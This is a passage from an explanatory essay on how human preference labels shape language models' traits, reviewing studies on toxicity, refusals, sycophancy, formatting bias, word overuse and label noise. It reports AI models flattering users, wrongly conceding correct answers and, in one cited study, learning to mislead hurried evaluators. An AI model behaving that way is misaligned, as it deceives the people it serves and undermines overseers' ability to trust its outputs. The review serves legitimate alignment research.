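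Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human annotators in this test and was also the evaluator in the table. DB-DPO's gains were smaller, about two points, when the evaluator was a GPT-6 model that had played no part in the training. The experiment shows that the method can shift a model from one AI's preferences towards another's. Real annotators would make the correction noisier, because they disagree with each other and with themselves.

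The method also depends on the trusted labels being independent of the judge. Suppose 40 per cent of the people who labelled the 500 pairs had secretly copied the same AI judge. The labellers as a group would then appear to prefer the longer answer 66 per cent of the time instead of 58. The judge's bias would look like 12 points instead of 20, and the corrected figure would be 68 per cent when it should have been 60.

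## Which traits of trained models have been traced to annotation?

The most convincing way to trace a trait to annotation is to train the same model twice, on labels that differ in one respect, and compare the results. Researchers have done this for toxicity, emotional awareness, refusals and some aspects of style. Most of the evidence on agreement with the user comes from patterns in preference data, which show what a model could have learned but not whether it did. The evidence on political leanings is little more than workers' accounts of their instructions.

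### Toxicity and emotional awareness

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels from different groups of people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a pool of 1,761 about gender, generated by a model without safety filtering, so some were nasty.

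Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

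| Labels compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences are real but small. Training on all annotators' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, about seven times the gap between women's and men's labels. This fits the evidence from PluriHarms that people's traits explain little of their disagreement. Annotators within each group also disagreed a lot.

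The experiment can't show whose labels are better. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but if it judges emotional awareness more as liberals do than as conservatives do, it will favour the model trained on liberals' labels. The seven models agree, but they all learned from the same participants, so a new sample of women and men might not produce the same gap.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the toxicity ratings before training.

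| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that preserving disagreement is about 53 per cent more effective than majority voting. But there were 5,475 individual ratings and at most 1,761 majority verdicts, and the main text doesn't mention matching the amounts of data. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of answers, so requiring complete agreement would have left around 260 answers. The two-point version also lost every neutral rating. Some of these differences may be due to having less data.

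Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give one label per answer (although some answers may have had no majority). Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity 3, 3 and 5. The majority rating is 3, but the average rounds to 4 because of one person's strong objection. A filter like NVIDIA's, which drops outliers, would tend to remove such objections.

In the test of rating scales, the researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers people had given on the five-point scale. They measured how much information the merging lost. The test is less informative about annotators than it looks, because people might judge differently if they had only two options to begin with.

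The training algorithm made a bigger difference than the annotators' identity. On the same amount of data, with toxicity and emotional awareness as joint goals, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers and reinforces the ones that score above average, lowered it by only 0.020. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced group of annotators and still lose most of the effect of their feedback because of the algorithm used.

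### Refusals

The clearest case of labels changing a reward model's values concerns harmful requests. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that finds recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, describes each in words, and estimates how it affects an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant. The paper applied the tool to seven preference datasets.

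On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the competing answers to those requests often contained unsafe material. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

The researchers then trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes and tested how often it chose the safe answer. It did so 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, a reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer 46.2 per cent of the time. It did about as well as the first model on mathematics and following instructions.

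Only the labels had changed, so they must have caused the difference. However, the researchers didn't train a chatbot with either reward model. The voters were also members of the public who chose what they liked. Paid annotators following rules like Surge's, which list requests a chatbot should refuse, might have produced the safer labels in the first place.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need to hear something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions.

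"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback contributes to sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how each feature affected annotators' choices, with the others held constant. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. But no feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

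Annotators may be right to prefer an agreeable answer, because the user may be correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far an answer agrees with the user and whether the user's claim deserves agreement. They applied it to Anthropic's 2022 dataset, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta built from deliberately varied answers.

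| Dataset | Preferred answer is more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2022 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these results weaken the simple view that annotators teach models to flatter. The gaps are modest and often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has stated a fact correctly. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, with a gap of 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

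Even a modest preference for agreeable answers in the annotations can have a large effect on the trained model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins 59 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data, which gives a score gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. At the idealised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, that gap would make the agreeable answer about 35 times as likely as its rival. This assumes that the reward model scores agreement itself and not something that often accompanies it, such as warmth or detail.

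#### How a slight bias grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that win rates alone don't determine whether a reward model will favour agreement. They consider a prompt where the user is wrong, and every pairing of an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each pair, they convert the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer into a score gap, then average the gaps. If the average is positive and the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's preferences, the reward model will on average score agreement higher, and mild optimisation against it will make the language model more sycophantic.

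Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten such pairs, a gap of 0.20 each time. In the tenth, 95 per cent prefer the correction, perhaps because the mistake is dangerous, and the gap is −2.94. The average gap is −0.11, so the reward model learns to favour correction even though annotators lean towards agreement in most pairs. A developer that counted wins, or reduced each pair to a majority verdict before training, would miss this.

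Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they compared 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that didn't. The sycophantic answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the reward model chose the best of several answers written by a language model, having more answers to choose from made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This connects reward scores to behaviour, but the researchers didn't change any labels, so the connection from labels to reward scores is still supported only by the theory.

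The organisation of the work could also matter, because annotators who write a prompt and then judge the answers may reward answers that share their own misconceptions. If so, a vendor could reduce sycophancy by having a different person judge the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, which fits the idea, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing prompt writers' judgments with other people's on the same prompts.

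#### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to the post, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

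OpenAI had made several changes at once, so this is a diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled experiment. Shapira and colleagues regard it as consistent with their theory. OpenAI didn't say how much of the main signal came from paid annotators. If much of it did, the annotators' labels were restraining the behaviour that people often blame on annotators.

### Length, lists and jargon

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits people's votes encourage in MultiPref, PRISM and data from an arena site. People favoured more verbose answers in all three datasets, most strongly in MultiPref. Bold and italic text helped an answer in MultiPref but made almost no difference in PRISM. Politeness helped in MultiPref and PRISM but not on the arena site.

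Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning on LMArena by 19 percentage points, even with length held constant. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. They estimate that 18 per cent of its annotators nevertheless prefer paragraphs. A model trained on the pooled labels would probably give these people lists too.

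Reward models can also develop preferences that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, and people mostly agreed. But when one version was full of jargon or vague claims, the reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges in more than half of the pairs.

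All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it won 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one was filled with jargon, it won 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models seem to have turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but the collection combines the human-labelled HelpSteer2 with datasets that AI models largely generated or labelled. Annotators may therefore not be responsible for the preference for jargon.

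To correct the reward models, the researchers trained them further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse, and on some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. This is good evidence that preference pairs can both create and remove such biases. But the same training raised disagreement about lists from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, because the models had favoured lists about as much as people did and now favoured them too little.

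### Overused words

Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "nuanced", and a popular explanation is that annotators like these words. Juzek and Ward tested this explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

Researchers first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. Only Instruct had gone through preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

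Next they generated pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of these words and one with few. They removed 21 words, including "delve", because people had begun to react against them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had studied those words in an earlier test with participants in India. The new test had 400 participants from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit annotators, and just over half passed the checks on attention and speed. Those who passed preferred the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance given 4,039 ratings.

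That preference is very weak. It gives a score gap of about 0.1, which at the idealised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would make the wordier abstract 2.6 times as likely as the plainer one, but Instruct used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as Base. The comparison is crude because participants judged whole abstracts, not single words, but it suggests that annotators' taste is only part of the explanation unless Meta optimised much harder than this calculation assumes.

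Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the two versions of Llama also differ in instruction tuning and safety training, though they know of no evidence that either causes overuse. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, seems a plausible cause to me, especially if another chatbot wrote the examples. Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from the United States or Europe, so their result doesn't support the common claim that chatbots picked up these words from the English of a particular region.

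### Political and cultural leanings

Chatbots' tendency to present both sides matches the preferences recorded in the PRISM dataset, whose participants often raised subjects such as abortion and religion. Movva and colleagues found that a neutral tone made an answer 9 percentage points more likely to be preferred. Stating a definite opinion made it 8 points less likely, and declining to offer any opinion made it 14 points less likely. Participants wanted the model to discuss the subject without taking sides too firmly.

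A model can also learn a leaning that its annotators don't have. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model trained on these labels might still give answers that emphasise sustainability a lower score when a user asks about the environment.

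*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models reflect the values of different countries less well after post-training than before it. The decline could come from any part of post-training, which includes example answers and AI feedback as well as annotators' comparisons.

The source of political bias is even less clear. Fulay and colleagues found political bias in reward models in 2024, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that the study did not establish where the bias came from. Ali and colleagues trained models on labels from liberals and conservatives, but they measured the models' emotional awareness and toxicity, not their political opinions.

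The remaining evidence is workers' reports. Some of xAI's tutors thought their training favoured right-wing beliefs, and Google's raters described a new rule that allowed slurs if the model was only repeating them. These reports are useful evidence of what the companies asked for, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of Grok or Gemini that isolates the effect of these instructions. Workers also can't see what happens to their labels. One GlobalLogic rater said in the Guardian investigation that Casilli reproduces, "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used".

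#### Google's denial

Google says that its suppliers' ratings do not "directly" affect its models. The same rater described being shown two responses to a prompt, choosing the one that fitted the guidelines better and rating any violations. This looks like a preference comparison, but a company can use those either to train a model or to evaluate it, so we can't tell from the task which purpose it served.

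Another worker on GlobalLogic's Google projects, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, told The Guardian that she entered information into the model as well as rating its answers. Google's disclosure for the EU market lists human-preference data in the post-training of Gemini 3 Pro. All of this is compatible with Google's statement if the training labels come from other people, or if "directly" excludes uses such as choosing between versions of a model. Google hasn't said who supplies the preference data, so the work of GlobalLogic's raters is weak evidence about where Gemini's values come from.

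### How much damage do wrong labels do?

Random annotation errors can do much more damage than merely weakening what a model learns. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added errors to preference labels for summaries and dialogue. Raising the error rate by 10 percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points. Removing low-confidence pairs helped only with certain kinds of error.

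With a limited dataset, a model can also learn from the individual mistakes, which probably explains part of the damage.

Majority voting is the usual defence against random errors, but it helped little in Ali and colleagues' experiment. Training on the majority rating for each answer reduced toxicity by 0.158, compared with 0.146 for training on a single rater's opinion. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, majority voting should have helped much more, so these raters seem to have mostly given their real opinions.

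Labelling errors that lean in one direction can change a model's traits as well as lower its quality. In Xia and colleagues' test of summaries, adding labels from a judge biased towards length did more harm than good. The LMArena result shows that a fairly small set of labels can have a large effect if they all favour the same trait. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave more permissive harm ratings, which might have a similar effect, but they didn't train a model to test this.

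### Where else could the traits come from?

#### The base model

A reward model can keep the values of the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data.

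The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 pairs, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through and never closed. Llama's reward model came to score words such as "families" and "marriages" higher, while Gemma's came to score words such as "choice" higher.

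More labels brought the two closer together, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to make them similar. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. For comparison, HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs. A developer that changed its base model and its vendor at the same time could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

This evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, which people don't normally ask chatbots for. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. Their own training runs also used models with only two or three billion parameters, though the difference between the Llama and Gemma models grew with size.

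#### AI judges and user profiles

AI judges can favour sycophantic answers more than people do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, commercial language models chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer that replaces annotators with such a judge could save money but make its model more sycophantic.

The instructions given to an AI judge also affect how often the trained model agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound desirable but might lead a judge to reward agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and, separately, with matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values produced inappropriate agreement about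 three percentage points more often. Values picked at random, by contrast, raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

A model can also become more sycophantic without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. This was more than twice the effect of the rubrics, though the comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different models and methods. A chatbot's flattery may therefore come from information it was given about the user, which is worth checking before blaming annotators.

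#### Written principles

Some developers also train models on written statements of how they should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in a separate test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

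A developer can therefore change a model's conduct by writing about good conduct, without asking annotators to compare answers. Anthropic still buys such comparisons and hasn't published how much the constitution and the comparisons each contribute to Claude's character.

### Steps that nobody has tested

Much of the pipeline has no causal evidence of this kind. For the following steps, researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that changes only that step, trains a chatbot or its reward model on the resulting human labels, and measures its values:

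- **Pay and contract terms.** No study compares models trained on labels from hourly workers and from workers who earn a fixed sum per approved item. The same is true of pay cuts, cancelled projects and keeping the client's identity secret.
- **Time limits.** Wen and colleagues showed that models can learn to mislead hurried evaluators, but they varied the reward used in training and not the time people had.
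- **Guidelines for people.** The rubric experiment changed an AI judge's instructions. Kern and colleagues trained models on labels from different screen layouts, but those models only detected hate speech and offensive language.
- **Review by other workers.** Skywork measured what its human checkers added, but mainly in terms of accuracy. The effect of consensus meetings, or of reviewers who reject a choice they dislike, is unknown.
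- **Drift and revised rubrics.** The evidence stops at changes in people's labels.
- **Secret use of chatbots.** Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated annotators who copied GPT-4, but only to test whether they could detect them.

The choice of vendor also belongs on this list and would be among the easiest to test. A developer with two vendors could send both the same few thousand comparisons under the same guidelines, then train one reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same base model. Before training, the developer could use Movva and colleagues' tool to find which traits each vendor's annotators had rewarded.
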